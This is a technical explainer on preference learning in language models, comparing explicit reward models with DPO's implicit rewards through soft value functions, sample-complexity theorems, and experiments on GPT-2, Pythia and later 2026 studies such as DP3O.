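For longer responses, the calculation works backwards from the last token. The value of a complete response is its reward. The value of a prefix is β times the log of the average of exp(v/β) over the next token, where v is the value of the prefix with that token added. Shi and colleagues derive this recursion. When earlier tokens have already contributed some of the reward, they use "soft value" only for the part that later tokens contribute.

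The soft value depends on the reference policy and on β, while the reward depends on neither. If the reference policy had a 90% probability of following a 0 with another 0, v(0) would rise to ln 2.8, and the optimal policy would choose 0 as the first token with probability 74%. At β = 0.5 with a uniform reference, the first-token weight v(0)/β is ln 5, which gives a probability of 83%. The earlier rule for changing β after training would instead double the old weight of ln 2, which gives 80%. The rule works on the probabilities of whole responses but not on a language model's token weights.

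Swamy and colleagues describe going from a reward to its optimal policy as harder than going from a policy to its implicit reward. The implicit reward only requires taking logarithms, but the optimal policy requires the soft values, which means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO trains the next-token scores directly, and at the optimum these scores are soft values, up to a shift for each prefix. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

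### A sparse reward and a dense policy

Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO needs more data, even if both classes contain the right answer. Their task has two-token responses again, now with d features per token. The true reward is

r*(a,b) = β·sᵀψ(a) + β·ψ₁(a,b).

The vector s is sparse, with only k of its d entries nonzero. The second term, ψ₁(a,b), is the first feature of the second token. It equals ψ₁(b) + mᵀψ(a), where m is dense, so the reward at the second token also depends on the first token.

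The reference policy draws the second token from the same distribution whatever the first token was, so the soft value of a first token a is β·mᵀψ(a) plus a constant. A reward model has to learn first-token weights of s, which are sparse, but a policy has to learn s + m, which is dense because the soft value adds m.

In Theorem 10, both methods are given the correct second-token weights, and every comparison is between two responses that repeat a single token. With n comparisons, reward learning achieves an average squared error of order √(k log d/n) in the reward differences between compared responses, ignoring smaller factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

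The reward model gets its better rate from an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. This penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, which helps when most of the true weights are zero. DPO has no matching penalty in this comparison.

Without the penalty, the advantage disappears. The policy's normalizer removes mᵀψ(a) from its implicit reward, so the two losses are

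- logistic regression with weights ω + m + e₁ for the reward model, and
- logistic regression with weights θ + e₁ for DPO,

on the same inputs, where e₁ picks out the first feature. They are the same function under θ = ω + m. The maximum-likelihood bound that Shi and colleagues quote puts the error of an unpenalized fit at order d/n or less, and it applies to either route.

DPO could also use the sparsity by penalizing the absolute values of the entries of θ − m instead of those of θ. In this task, developers could compute m before collecting any labels, because it depends only on the features, the reference policy and the second-token weights. Shi and colleagues prove that an ℓ₁ penalty centered on a known vector keeps the better rate, a result they need for the reward model. Their lower bound for DPO doesn't rule this out, because it comes from the worst case over all weight vectors in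 a ball, most of which have no sparse structure.

Reward learning still has a practical advantage. A penalty centered on zero suits a sparse reward without any preparation, whereas DPO first requires the soft values, which are very hard to compute for a real language model.

The size of the gap also depends on n. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, ignoring constants and coverage factors, the bounds are:

| Comparisons | Reward learning with ℓ₁, at most | DPO, at least | RLHF policy, at most |
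|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Above roughly 29,000 comparisons, the lower bound for DPO falls below the upper bound for reward learning, so the theorem no longer separates them.

The last column comes from Theorem 11, which bounds the shortfall in regularized value. RLHF's bound is of order (k log d/n)^(1/4), and DPO's lower bound is again d/n. The two bounds cross much sooner, near 3,000 comparisons. RLHF's bound has a fourth root because the proof uses the linear argument, which takes the square root of the squared reward error. The quadratic argument from the earlier error analysis would give √(k log d/n) instead.

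### Training also moves the features

These theorems treat the features as fixed. Developers usually train every weight in the network, which changes the features as well as the heads.

Even if the reward model and the policy start from the same checkpoint, their networks differ after the first training step, and more training can increase the difference. Reward training adjusts the network so that its final vector predicts which response people will pick, while DPO adjusts it so that its next-token probabilities predict that choice.

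For small changes to its weights, each model is approximately linear in all of them, and its features are the gradients of its output. The reward model's features are the gradients of uᵀh(x,y), and the policy's are the gradients of log π(y|x). These two functions are different, so starting from the same weights doesn't make the features equal. For larger changes, the gradients shift during training, so neither model has fixed features and the losses are no longer convex.

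Freezing the network would keep h fixed, but the reward head would still use the final vector, while the language model would use the vectors before each token.

### Freezing parts of GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and harmful responses. They then trained policies on 10,000 prompts with three random seeds, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. As described earlier, RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy and used the true reward, and DPO did better whenever they restricted the reward model.

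Every DPO run used the online version. DPO also received exact preference probabilities from the true reward instead of individual labels, so label noise can't explain why it did worse with the half-frozen policy. The RLHF runs replaced PPO with a regression that fits the policy's implicit reward differences to the reward model's differences. The experiments show what happens when one model can adapt less than the other, but they don't include a case where both models share features, because the heads are different throughout.

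A separate experiment compared how well the two kinds of reward can be learned from limited data. Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. One set of labels recorded which response was better, and the other recorded which was safer. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model did better than the DPO policy on both sets of labels.

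Shi and colleagues present this result as support for Theorem 10. But they trained the reward models with the ordinary preference loss, without the ℓ₁ penalty that produces the theorem's advantage. The result fits the broader idea that rewards are easier to learn than policies, but it doesn't test the mechanism in the proof unless training favors sparse rewards even without a penalty.

### Summaries from the same checkpoint

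Swamy and colleagues controlled more of the differences between the routes. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons of forum-post summaries. For each size, the reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same comparisons for one epoch. The reward model had a single linear layer in place of the language model's output layer. Both training methods updated all the weights.

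They then compared three rewards on held-out comparisons:

1. A whole-response reward, from the linear layer.
2. A token-wise reward, which adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens and has no reference policy.
3. DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities.

The whole-response reward had the highest validation likelihood, followed by the token-wise reward and then DPO's. When Swamy and colleagues used each reward to choose the best of many sampled summaries, the win rates were in the same order.

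The reward models used ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two. Swamy and colleagues chose the low rate because it made DPO policies better, but a rate that improves the policy may not give the most accurate implicit reward. Likelihood also depends on the scale of the rewards, but scale alone can't account for the whole difference because the best-of-many test depends only on how the rewards rank.

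The two-token example suggests a simpler explanation for the gap between DPO and two-stage training, which Swamy and colleagues treat as a puzzle. They call this setup a "relatively faithful implementation" of their theorem for equal reward and policy classes, but using the same architecture doesn't make the classes equal, so the theorem doesn't imply that the two methods produce the same policy here.

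They also tested other explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely improved the policy, so extra training data was probably not the cause. Two-stage training also kept its advantage when all the comparisons came from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, so a reward model's ability to use more varied data can't be the full explanation.

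Their explanation is that rewards are simpler than policies, so the gap should vanish when the two are equally complex. It nearly vanished in the earlier test with two-word summaries, and it did vanish in the test that scored word overlap with a reference summary. Another epoch of DPO still raised the overlap score slightly, so there was room to improve.

Token-level normalization also predicts the two-word result. A one-token response has only one normalizer, which depends only on the prompt and cancels. The two-word summaries were limited to five tokens, so few prefixes could introduce normalizers that don't cancel. The overlap result is harder to explain this way because those summaries were full length.

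### Rewards that depend on particular words

A rival account is based on how training on one response affects others. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare explicit rewards, which come from a linear head, with the implicit rewards of language models. They argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words in a response.

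Suppose the network is frozen, each response is one token, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". The normalizers cancel, so the difference in log-probability is (U_Yes − U_No)ᵀh(x), and training changes only the weight vectors for "Yes" and "No". The vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" do not change, so their implicit rewards remain tied, and the model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model uses one weight vector for all responses. If the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes", training on "Yes" and "No" also teaches the reward model to rank "Sure" above "Nope".

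Razin and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2 for any frozen network, provided that both models can rank the training pairs perfectly. When each response is one token, both models are linear in fixed features, but the language model has a separate block of features for each token. This cause is separate from the normalizers in Shi and colleagues' account.

With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie, because the implicit reward of a paraphrase can fall. Training raises the probability of the preferred response's tokens at the expense of other tokens that would fit in the same place, and a paraphrase uses those other tokens.

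Razin and colleagues tested this by training four small language models to prefer four statements of agreement over four statements of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit rewards were still right every time, but implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

They ran a larger comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, updating all the weights. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each reward ranked correctly:

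| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75% | 65% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97% | 97% |
| RewardMATH | Other math problems | 99% | 52% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Explicit rewards did much better when the wording or form changed but the subject stayed the same. On new subjects they had no advantage, and after training on UltraFeedback they did ten percentage points worse. Razin and colleagues leave open why this reversal occurs.

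Two differences between the heads don't explain the gap either. Explicit rewards kept their advantage when their heads used the vectors at every token, and removing the reference policy from the implicit rewards didn't close the gap.

Another experiment provides evidence against the idea that implicit rewards do badly because a language model must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. Each prompt described a graph, and the correct response was a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. Although the language model never produced a correct route, its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward.

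The soft value function helps explain how this is possible. Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 10β more than an incorrect one, and the reference policy completes a prefix correctly once in a million tries. The soft value of that prefix is β·ln(1 + 10⁻⁶ × (e¹⁰ − 1)), or about 0.02β. The probabilities of early tokens hardly need to change, because correct completions remain rare even when their odds increase 22,000-fold. Soft values matter much more for tasks where the reference policy often succeeds.

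Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing good answers may still explain why DPO policies perform worse than RLHF policies. Their experiments measure how well rewards rank responses and don't compare the policies. They also criticize Shi and colleagues' theorem for using unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward.

### Tests from 2026

Explicit rewards also score higher on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO averages 55.4, while an explicit reward model of the same size averages 68.0. But the two models were trained separately, so the difference may have little to do with their heads.

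Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran a more controlled test. They labeled conversations using a reward model based on Mistral 7B, so they knew the true preference probabilities. They then trained explicit and implicit rewards from the same 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoints. Unlike Swamy and colleagues, they used the same learning rate and batch size for both kinds of reward.

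The explicit reward predicted the true probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implicit reward memorized them, while the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at chance. They attribute this to the language model's much larger head. But equal learning rates don't guarantee equal progress, and an explicit reward with over a billion trainable weights might also memorize the labels if it trained for longer. The test shows which labels each model learns under those settings, which may be fewer than it could represent.

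Zhang and colleagues then used the explicit reward to improve DPO. In their method, DP3O, the explicit model estimates the probability p̂ that people prefer the recorded winner. DPO then trains with a target of α + (1 − α)p̂ for that response, instead of the usual 1. The policy trains only on the original responses.

If the reward and the policy shared features, DPO would return the same policy for every α. The original loss has zero gradient at the best fit ω̂, and so does the loss for the estimated probabilities, because a policy with the same features can match those probabilities exactly. In the experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, DP3O raised the average win rate from 63% to 68%, which is further evidence that the reward and policy models don't behave as if they shared features.

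The comparison also included iterative DPO, in which the explicit reward repeatedly labels new responses from the policy. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with some of the original labels flipped:

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| 30% | 49% | 60% | 54% |
| 45% | 38% | 40% | 11% |

The method that relied most on the explicit reward did best with clean labels, but far worse than ordinary DPO when 45% of the labels were flipped. This was because each round trained the policy on the reward model's mistaken choices as if they were certain. DP3O uses the same unreliable reward model but keeps that model's estimated probabilities, so uncertain comparisons influence the policy less.
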